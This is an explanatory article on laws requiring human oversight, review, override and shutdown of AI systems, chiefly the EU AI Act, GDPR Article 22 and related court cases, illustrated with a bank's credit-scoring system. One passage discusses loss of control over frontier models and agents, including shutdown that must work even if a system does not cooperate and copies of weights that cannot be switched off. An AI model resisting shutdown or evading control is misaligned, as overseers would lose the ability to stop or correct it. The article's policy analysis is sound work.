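# Legal and policy requirements for human oversight and shutdown of AI systems

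## What do human oversight and shutdown rules require, and of whom?

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by people who can understand, question, overrule or stop it. Lawmakers have begun to require it over the past decade. Some of the most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which sets strict requirements for systems whose errors can deprive someone of a job or a loan, or put their safety at risk. Data protection law entitles people to human involvement in some automated decisions about them, and product safety law lets authorities pull a dangerous product from sale. Other rules concern shutdown capability, the technical and organisational means to stop an AI system. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to have this capability.

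These rules bind different people and ask different things of them. An ordinary bank loan is enough to bring four separate duties into play.

### One loan application, four duties

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. A woman applies online for an €8,000 loan to replace her car, the system gives her a low score, and the bank refuses the loan.

EU law treats the scorer as a high-risk AI system, meaning one that the AI Act subjects to strict duties because of its use or because it is a safety component. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection. The scorer is high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a score that only supports a decision on consumer credit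 or a mortgage. A chatbot that helps the applicant fill in the form is not high-risk, nor is a system that only values collateral.

As the provider, the software company must design the scorer so that people can oversee it. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the bank's staff must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider may build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the bank to carry out, or both.

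The bank is the deployer, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also monitor the scorer, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Banks that comply with their existing internal governance rules are treated as meeting the monitoring duty. This provision mentions only monitoring, so the better reading is that the duty to suspend still applies to them.

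A loan applicant can ask for a person to be involved in an automated credit decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her the right not to be subject to a decision made without meaningful human involvement if it significantly affects her. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions, which are her express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. For consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), is broader. It applies wherever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a bank employee makes the final decision. The applicant may demand a comprehensible explanation, give her own point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision, but Article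 18(8) does not oblige the bank to change its decision.

Her position depends on where she lives, because a directive takes effect only through national law, as the Library of Congress explained in *European Union* (2023). The new rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). Spain missed that date and had still not passed its reform, Qué! reported the next day in *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). The directive also excludes loans for buying property, so a mortgage applicant with the same low score would have to rely on another law, such as the GDPR.

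Finally, the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can order the scorer off the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that has reason to think a system poses a risk must evaluate it. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must impose its own restrictions.

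As of December 2026, the duties of the software company and the bank do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July and deferred the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Because Article 79 orders require a breach of the Act, authorities will have little to enforce against a credit-scoring system before then.

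A bank that writes its own credit scorer and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. If it hires a contractor to write the software, it may still be the provider, because the definition covers anyone who "has" a system developed. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control a company must have over outsourced work to count as the provider. When a credit agency runs the scorer and sells its scores to banks, the European Commission's example treats the agency as the deployer. The agency would then have to staff the oversight, though its employees may never see the loan application.

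### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Discussions of oversight usually classify arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. Both phrases come from military usage, where they distinguish weapons that need an operator's approval for each attack from weapons that attack unless an operator intervenes.

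A third phrase, "human in command", means that people decide whether, when and how to use a system, and can withdraw it. The phrase became common through the ethics guidelines of an expert group advising the European Commission. The group delivered them in March 2019, according to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

At the bank, a loan officer is in the loop if she must approve or refuse each file before the letter goes out. Two analysts are on the loop if the scorer answers applicants within seconds while they watch the refusal rates and can halt it. The credit committee is in command because it chose to use the scorer for car loans but not for business loans.

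All three can be true of one system at the same time. The bank might let the scorer automatically approve the highest-scoring applications and refuse the lowest-scoring ones, and send only the rest to loan officers. Whether there is a human in the loop then depends on the applicant's score. If a statute simply required a human in the loop, the bank and its regulator would be left to argue over which applications it covered.

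Which decision the rule covered was also open to dispute. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies credit information to banks, which make the lending decisions. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union announced its ruling that SCHUFA's credit score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, to the extent that banks give it a determining role. The German court that referred the case believed that they did. A bank employee's approval does not avoid the prohibition if the score has already determined the outcome.

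A label also leaves out the person's working conditions. An officer with 200 files to clear in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. She may see the score without the income figures behind it, and she may need a manager's signature to depart from the score but not to follow it. She still counts as being in the loop, but these conditions, combined with automation bias (the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output), may mean that she changes very few decisions.

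Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act list what overseers must be able to do and what the deployer must give them, instead of using the three phrases. This is an improvement, but the list omits time, unless it counts as "support", and firms can still reduce the list to a label. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart can show that a firm has a loan officer, but it is poor evidence that she has ever refused to follow the scorer.

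Article 14 comes close to a strict in-the-loop rule in one case, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

### Review, override, pause and shutdown

What the person actually does may matter more than where the person stands. Laws often run together four acts that have quite different effects.

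| Act | At the bank | A provision of EU law that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | An officer re-examines one score and the refusal that followed | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
| Override | The officer grants the loan despite the score | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) |
| Pause | The bank stops using the scorer while the supplier looks for a fault | AI Act, Article 26(5) |
| Shutdown | The supplier, or an authority, takes the scorer out of service | AI Act, Article 79 (recall) |

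Suppose a software update makes the scorer misread part-time wages. A review of one file may reveal the error. An override helps only that applicant, and the next part-time worker will get the same wrong score. A pause protects everyone who applies from then on, but earlier refusals stand until someone reopens them. If the bank permanently shuts down its own installation, the supplier's other customers keep using theirs.

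The wording of the laws blurs these differences. In the Consumer Credit Directive, "human intervention" means an explanation, a hearing and a review, all of which can happen while the scoring system keeps running. In Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, "intervene" means to act on the running system itself. The same provision calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure, but it does not distinguish between a temporary halt and a permanent one or specify who may restart the system.

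The system must halt in a safe state, one in which the stopped system causes no further harm. This is fairly intuitive for an industrial robot. For a credit-scoring system, someone has to decide what a safe state is, and the sensible choice is presumably to pass unfinished applications to the bank's staff. If the stop caused them all to be refused by default, it would harm the applicants it was meant to protect.

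Orders from the state need the same care, because withdrawing a system differs from recalling it. The European Commission defines withdrawal as a measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as one aimed at getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If an authority ordered only a withdrawal, new customers could not get the scorer, but the bank's copy would keep running.

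### Four reasons, four designs

Which of these acts a law should guarantee depends on its purpose. Lawmakers and commentators give several reasons for oversight, often together, and those reasons support different designs.

Safety is the most familiar reason for requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Reducing harm calls for good monitoring and a quick way to stop the system, but not necessarily for a person in each decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert's warning that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. If a credit-scoring system makes fewer mistakes with an automatic cut-off than with a tired loan officer overseeing it, safety is a reason to prefer the cut-off.

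Concern for human dignity is a reason to have a loan officer review automated credit decisions. In his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, Thomas Helbing ties the GDPR rule to the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. This objection applies even if the scoring system is more accurate than any banker. Meeting it requires a person who listens to the applicant and has the power to decide differently, which a stop button does not provide. A two-minute review may not respect the applicant's dignity either.

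Accountability requires that someone can answer for the refusal afterwards, which takes named overseers with real authority and records of what the system did. The AI Act partly provides for both, through the staffing duty in Article 26 and a duty on deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Accountability is only nominal if an employee signs and takes the blame for decisions she has no power to change.

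The last reason is to keep control of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. The worry is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Reviewing outputs one by one does little to prevent this, especially with AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps and act on other systems with little supervision. An agent may have moved money or changed files before anyone reads its report.

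People with this worry therefore prioritize shutdown. They want it to work during both training and use, even if the system does not cooperate. They also have to consider how many copies exist, because anyone with a copy of a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off for everybody, but after publishing them it can switch off only its own copy.

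A design that serves one of these purposes well can fail another completely. If the bank gave every refused applicant an hour with a loan officer, it would do much to respect applicants' dignity. But it could still miss that the scorer refuses people from one district twice as often as people with the same income elsewhere, because no officer sees enough files to notice. Two analysts with a dashboard might find the pattern within a week without speaking to an applicant.

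## How did human oversight go from an ethics principle to binding law?

Human oversight began partly as law, long before anyone drew up ethics principles for AI. In 1978, France restricted decisions based on computer profiles of people, and the European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995. Robot and AI ethics added a different concern, keeping the machines themselves under control. A set of ethics guidelines combined the two concerns in 2019, and the EU then turned only part of those guidelines into Article 14 of the AI Act.

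### France's 1978 law and the 1995 Directive

Early in 1974 the French press and public reacted angrily to SAFARI, a government project to use a single identifying number for each person across all public registers. The prime minister forbade officials to link any more files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had harmed anyone's liberties. It was worried about the future, particularly because computers had a reputation for never being wrong. A computer can detect contradictions in its data, the commission wrote, but it cannot detect when logically correct reasoning is false, slanted or legally objectionable. The results would still carry authority, and the people who had used the computer would usually have an interest in invoking that authority.

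The Commission Informatique et libertés accepted that officials could use computers to prepare a decision, provided that they really exercised their own judgement before making it. It saw that this might be difficult because an official can rarely analyse a complex model and has only her common sense with which to challenge the specialists who built it, so in practice power passes to them. The commission therefore wanted the specialists to disclose their data and the reasoning behind their programs.

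Parliament settled the law's final text in December 1977, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Under Article 2, no court could base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of them. Public bodies and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the data and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them. Forty years later, *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) proposed a ban for courts in almost the same words, and a parliamentary committee adopted it.

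According to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), fewer than a handful of countries had a rule like France's before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. The paper lists only Portugal and Spain besides France. Article 15 of the Directive required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

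The European Commission gave different reasons for this at different stages. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, since someone whom an institution judges only by a "data shadow" cannot influence the outcome. By 1992 it was concerned that the decision-maker might give too much weight to an apparently objective result and so abdicate responsibility, which is very close to what the French commission had feared. The first reason supports giving the applicant a hearing, while the second supports having an alert and independent official, whether or not the applicant ever meets her.

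Bygrave quotes two examples from the Commission's 1992 draft. An employer could not reject a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. A lender could approve loans automatically, but had to protect applicants with bad scores, for example by withholding the answer until staff had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. The Commission refused, arguing that consent is a poor safeguard for someone, such as a job-seeker, who is not on equal terms with the other side. The GDPR, which replaced the Directive in 2018, does include an exception for explicit consent.

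Article 15 seems to have had little practical effect. Bygrave compared it to a house of cards because the right applied only if four conditions were all met. FIDIS, a European research network, later looked for case law on the article and found none. Much of the difficulty lay in the word "solely". Read very strictly, it would leave the article covering almost nothing, since people write the programs. Bygrave suggested a more workable reading, in which a decision is solely automated if nobody actively assesses the machine's result before it becomes final. Even on that reading, an applicant who objected successfully gained only a critical review of the criteria behind the decision, and the organisation did not have to change those criteria.

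### Kill switches and ethics guidelines

AI researchers took a different approach to human control. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. Under the "Human Control" principle, people should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". This covers the choice people make before using a system but does not address whether they can stop it afterwards.

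A month later, the European Parliament addressed shutdown in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Members called it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times. The resolution became known for its kill switches, but its provision for them is modest. Under an annexed model licence, designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" so far as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. The licence was part of a proposed voluntary code, and Parliament could only use the resolution to ask the Commission to propose legislation.

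In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to write ethics guidelines. The group's first draft, that December, listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, with human oversight and respect for human autonomy as separate entries. The final guidelines of April 2019 merged those two into "human agency and oversight", the first of seven requirements. The group stated that all seven were equally important, and the order probably follows its list of underlying ethical principles, which also began with respect for human autonomy.

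Under "agency", the group included the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, which it took from data protection law. Under "oversight", it described three arrangements, human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command, and added that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. In an accompanying checklist, the group asked developers whether they had a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether that procedure would abort the process entirely, abort part of it, or hand control to a person. The AI Act does not specify which of these three a stop procedure must do.

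*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent AI documents and found human control of technology in 69% of them. That tied for last among the study's eight themes, while fairness appeared in all 36 documents and privacy in 97%. The human control category was also broad, covering human review of automated decisions, the ability to opt out of them, and general statements that people should stay in control. Because the researchers chose well-known documents, the figure reflects what prominent institutions were publishing and doesn't measure how many organisations had accepted a duty they could fail to meet.

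### From the White Paper to Article 14

In its February 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission based its case for a law on a gap in existing legislation, not on unusual agreement about human control. It wrote that existing law already reflected several of the expert group's requirements, but that in many sectors no legislation specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight.

The White Paper proposed compulsory human oversight for high-risk uses and gave examples of the forms it could take. A rule might allow only a person to reject an application for social security benefits. An AI system might be allowed to refuse someone a credit card if a person could review the refusal afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button, or its designers might make it stop by itself when poor visibility made its sensors unreliable. Nobody is supervising the car when it stops by itself,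 so the Commission was already using "oversight" to include limits that engineers set in advance.

In April 2021 the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, which made human oversight one of several requirements that a high-risk system would have to meet before sale. The EU regulates machinery and toys in the same way. The Commission said that it had derived the requirements from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted, and that many diligent firms already met them. Providers could choose their own technical solutions, so the law would not have to name methods that might soon be out of date. The Commission also had a constitutional reason to use product rules, since they fit well within the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market, on which the draft mainly relied.

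Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then had to agree on the text. Their versions of Article 14 differ in a few important words.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers' grasp of the system's capacities and limitations | "fully understand" | "understand" | "sufficiently understand" | "properly understand" |
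| Means of stopping | "Stop" button or similar procedure | The same | The same, with a halt in a safe state, unless interference would increase risks or impair performance | The same, with a halt in a safe state and no stated exception |
| Confirming a biometric match | Two people | Two people separately, with possible exemptions for police, migration and border uses | Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Two such people separately, with the Council's exemptions |

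Nobody fully understands a large neural network, including the people who trained it. Taken literally, the Commission's word "fully" would have kept many modern systems off the market, though firms and regulators would more likely have agreed to ignore it. The word "properly" sets a standard that a trained employee can meet, but it leaves room for argument about what counts as proper.

Parliament strengthened the duty by adding a safe state, since a provider now has to plan for what happens after someone presses the stop button. Parliament's exception for performance could have undone much of this, because stopping a system nearly always impairs its performance and a provider could have invoked the exception almost at will. The negotiators dropped the exception but kept the Council's wording that overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which some providers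 may try to use to similar effect.

The Council's text let national or EU law waive the second check on biometric matches in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the check would be disproportionate. Governments had an interest in quick identification. But a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exemption weakens the safeguard in some of the cases where an error does the person the most harm.

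One of the larger improvements on the 2021 draft is outside Article 14, in Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained and properly supported people. The draft had left deployers, which it called "users", free to organise their own staff for oversight, and mentioned overseers' competence only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles. The Council and Parliament both wanted firmer language. The new duty closes a gap that good design could not, since a bank could otherwise have bought a credit-scoring system with an excellent override function and assigned it to someone who was afraid to use it.

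### From autonomy to product safety

The expert group had paired human oversight with human agency, but the final Act largely omits agency. Parliament tried to keep it. Its 2023 text included an article of general principles for all AI systems, beginning with human agency and oversight, which it tied to dignity and personal autonomy. In the final Act, this language appears only in a recital. The binding text of Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and its stated aim is to reduce risks.

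The difference is considerable for people subject to a system's decisions, because a design rule for providers does not give a refused loan applicant the right to a hearing. Article 14 also barely addresses the question raised at Asilomar of whether to delegate a decision at all. Elsewhere, the Act bans a short list of practices but leaves that choice to the system's buyer for most other uses.

Still, the product rule reaches cases that the older law missed. Article 15 of the 1995 Directive applied only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation could try to escape it by adding a person to the process. Article 14 of the AI Act covers a credit scoring system even when a person is involved in the decision. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The French commission had described the same danger in 1975, and the European Commission had cited it in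 1992, but neither the French law nor the Directive required anyone to design systems to counter it.

Some scholars had asked for this kind of change. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces the history of data protection rules on automated decisions and examines the role of dignity in them. In a paper for the We Robot conference, Jones criticised laws that focus on automation and neglect how people and machines work together. She drew on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who had shown in 1983 that automation meant to make operators' work easier could make it harder. Jones concluded that humans will always be in the loop somewhere, and that policymakers should offer general guidance on design instead of reacting afterwards. Article 14 is at least a rule about design, and it addresses the overseer's understanding and the system's interface together.

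The Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu was less hopeful in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (2020), written before the Commission's draft appeared. She argued that human oversight attracts lawmakers because it is easy to implement and observe, and that it could therefore become a formality that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Article 14 is more specific than the policies she was criticising, but her objection still seems to apply, since firms offer organisational charts as proof of oversight.

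*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) criticised the product-safety model itself. Under this model, private standards bodies write the technical specifications, and a provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The paper expected much of the real rule-making to happen in these bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights. The Commission's case for flexibility is a fair reply for stop buttons, since engineers can specify how quickly a machine must halt and test whether it does. It is a much weaker reply for autonomy and dignity, because a standards committee has no comparable test for whether a bank has treated a refused applicant as a person.

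## When can a person demand that a human decide?

A refused loan applicant can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not give her a general right to have a person decide. Where the article allows a fully automated decision, a person gets involved only afterwards, and usually only if the applicant asks.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. The cancellation of a contract or the loss of a benefit is a legal effect. A refused loan arguably isn't, because nobody is legally entitled to one, but it can be similarly significant. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement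 as examples. Most targeted advertising falls outside the article.

The three exceptions, for contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent, come with different safeguards. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require them to include human intervention, although recital 71 suggests that they should.

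The bank's case depends largely on whether the automated decision is "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities read that word strictly in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). An automated decision is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need a machine to sift them. A bank that already employs loan officers would find it harder to argue that it needs automation, though it could point out that online customers expect an answer within seconds. The bank could ask for consent instead, but the Commission's old objection about people who are not on equal terms also applies to loan applicants.

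### A prohibition or a right to object?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the applicant has to invoke Article 22 before it protects her. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) pointed out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the choice has far-reaching consequences for the people concerned and for the organisations. If she must invoke it, the bank can let the scorer refuse applicants automatically and provide a loan officer only for the few who object. If the article prohibits such decisions by default, the bank needs one of the three exceptions before it refuses anyone automatically.

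The wording suggests a right that people must invoke. The article uses the phrase "shall have the right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to rights such as access and erasure that people exercise by making a request. The exceptions, however, suggest a ban that applies even if nobody objects. It would be odd to require explicit consent for something that a company could already do to anyone who did not object. Relying on people to object is also difficult in practice, because they often do not know that a machine made the decision.

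Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A data protection authority can therefore act against a bank even if no customer has complained.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a person whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general outline of its method, but withheld the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to pursue the matter,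 and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden.

The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that if producing the score were only preparation, people could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Wiesbaden court described a lending practice in which an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases.

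SCHUFA cannot tell from its own software whether it is making automated decisions, because the same score counts as a decision if a bank follows it but not if the bank gives it little weight. The judgment did not end credit scoring in Germany. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption permits the scoring.

It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends beyond credit. The Dutch government asked its data protection authority about tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for checks, and the authority answered in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). A member of parliament then asked whether the European reading was stricter than the authority's, according to *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid,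 2025). Selection for a check can mean months of waiting for someone who depends on the money, even though it is not itself a refusal.

### An explanation that someone can use

An applicant can hardly use her right to contest a decision if she cannot find out why she was refused. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, for meaningful information about the logic involved, but Dun & Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrecy.

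The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not satisfy this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer late payment. A company can no longer withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation and may still keep the formula from her.

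The Dutch authority has since drafted guidelines that separate general explanations of a decision process from specific ones. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the authority sees the explanation as a way for people to check whether the processing is accurate and to use their other rights. A general explanation may tell our applicant that income matters, but she needs the specific one to discover that the scorer misread her part-time wages.

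### When is human involvement meaningful?

Under the 2018 guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person whose involvement is only a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

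The Amsterdam court of appeal applied much the same test in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that specialised staff in Kraków then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

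Uber did not show the appeal judges what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers in person. The court concluded that the human intervention was little more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. In the parallel case, it ordered Ola to explain automated decisions about rides and pay, including its use of fraud-probability scores. Uber's explanations were inadequate, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

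The first court found the requirement that two employees agree to be a convincing safeguard. The appeal shows that the burden of proof can decide such a case. The drivers could not have known how anyone in Kraków worked, so they would probably have lost again if the burden had been theirs.

Newer Dutch guidance is meant to help organisations answer such questions in advance. For its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens drew on court decisions, research and its staff's experience, and used Article 14 of the AI Act to interpret the GDPR. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version, released in July 2025, covers people, technology and its design, process, and governance, and calls for assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's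 inputs.

A loan officer who sees only the score and the data that produced it can do little more than repeat the calculation less accurately. She adds something when she can consider facts that were not in the scoring data, such as a signed contract for a new job. The CAIDP, an American advocacy group, told the authority that human intervention must be active, informed, empowered and accountable, and that the mere presence of a human is not enough.

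PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* records other respondents' view that meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. This seems too pessimistic for many loans, because an officer can judge an applicant's finances without understanding the model. The objection is stronger when the pattern the machine found is the only evidence, as with a driver's fraud score based on thousands of trips. In such a case, a reviewer who finds no independent reason for suspicion should arguably clear the driver, but doing so would take confidence.

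### Stronger duties for platform work

The EU went further for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human to make any decision that restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account, or that does equivalent harm. Platforms cannot rely on consent or contractual necessity as an exception.

The directive also covers decisions that automated systems support, so workers do not have to prove that a decision was "solely" automated. They can demand an explanation and talk to a contact person who has the authority to discuss the decision. For a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where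 that is impossible, pay compensation.

Some of its most useful provisions protect the reviewers. They must have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding it. An employee in Kraków who kept reinstating drivers would have a legal defence if her manager complained about her numbers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so courts have had almost no opportunity to apply them.

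### Britain and Brussels loosen the rule

Brazil and California have comparable rights, but the United Kingdom has loosened the rule it took from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The UK regulator, the ICO, confirms in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

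A British organisation may now let a machine make most significant decisions, even if they fit none of the three exceptions. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", but ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements meet that test, so a future government could make it easier to meet.

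The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. These changes are separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" with a statement that solely automated decisions are allowed only in the three existing cases. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether" a human could make it instead.

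AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. That reading of the first change is questionable, because "only where" is still a prohibition, arguably a clearer one than the present text. The second change matters more, because under it a bank with plenty of loan officers could still call an automatic refusal necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in credit and employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

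National governments first appeared to reject the proposed change to Article 22. A Council draft in early 2026 dropped it, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. By April, a compromise had brought part of it back. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the right and its exceptions would keep their current wording, but recital 38 would explain that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept this explanation. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, so companies would get much of what the Commission had offered them, though less securely.

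Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments by then. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Negotiations can start only after that, so Article 22 still applies unchanged in December 2026.

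The Commission's proposal to limit requests for personal data is a less conspicuous part of the package, but it could matter just as much to people who want to contest a decision. Companies could refuse requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Turki (2026) points out in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers. The Council's drafts are narrower and would require the company to show that the person intended to abuse the request.

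### Is a human decision worth having?

The usual reasons for the right are dignity and the ability to contest a decision. A refused loan applicant can give a loan officer reasons to reconsider, and the officer can respond to them, including reasons that nobody anticipated when designing the form. An automated scoring system can only process the fields it has. This is a strong argument for review on request, since people who ask for a review are disproportionately likely to have something to add.

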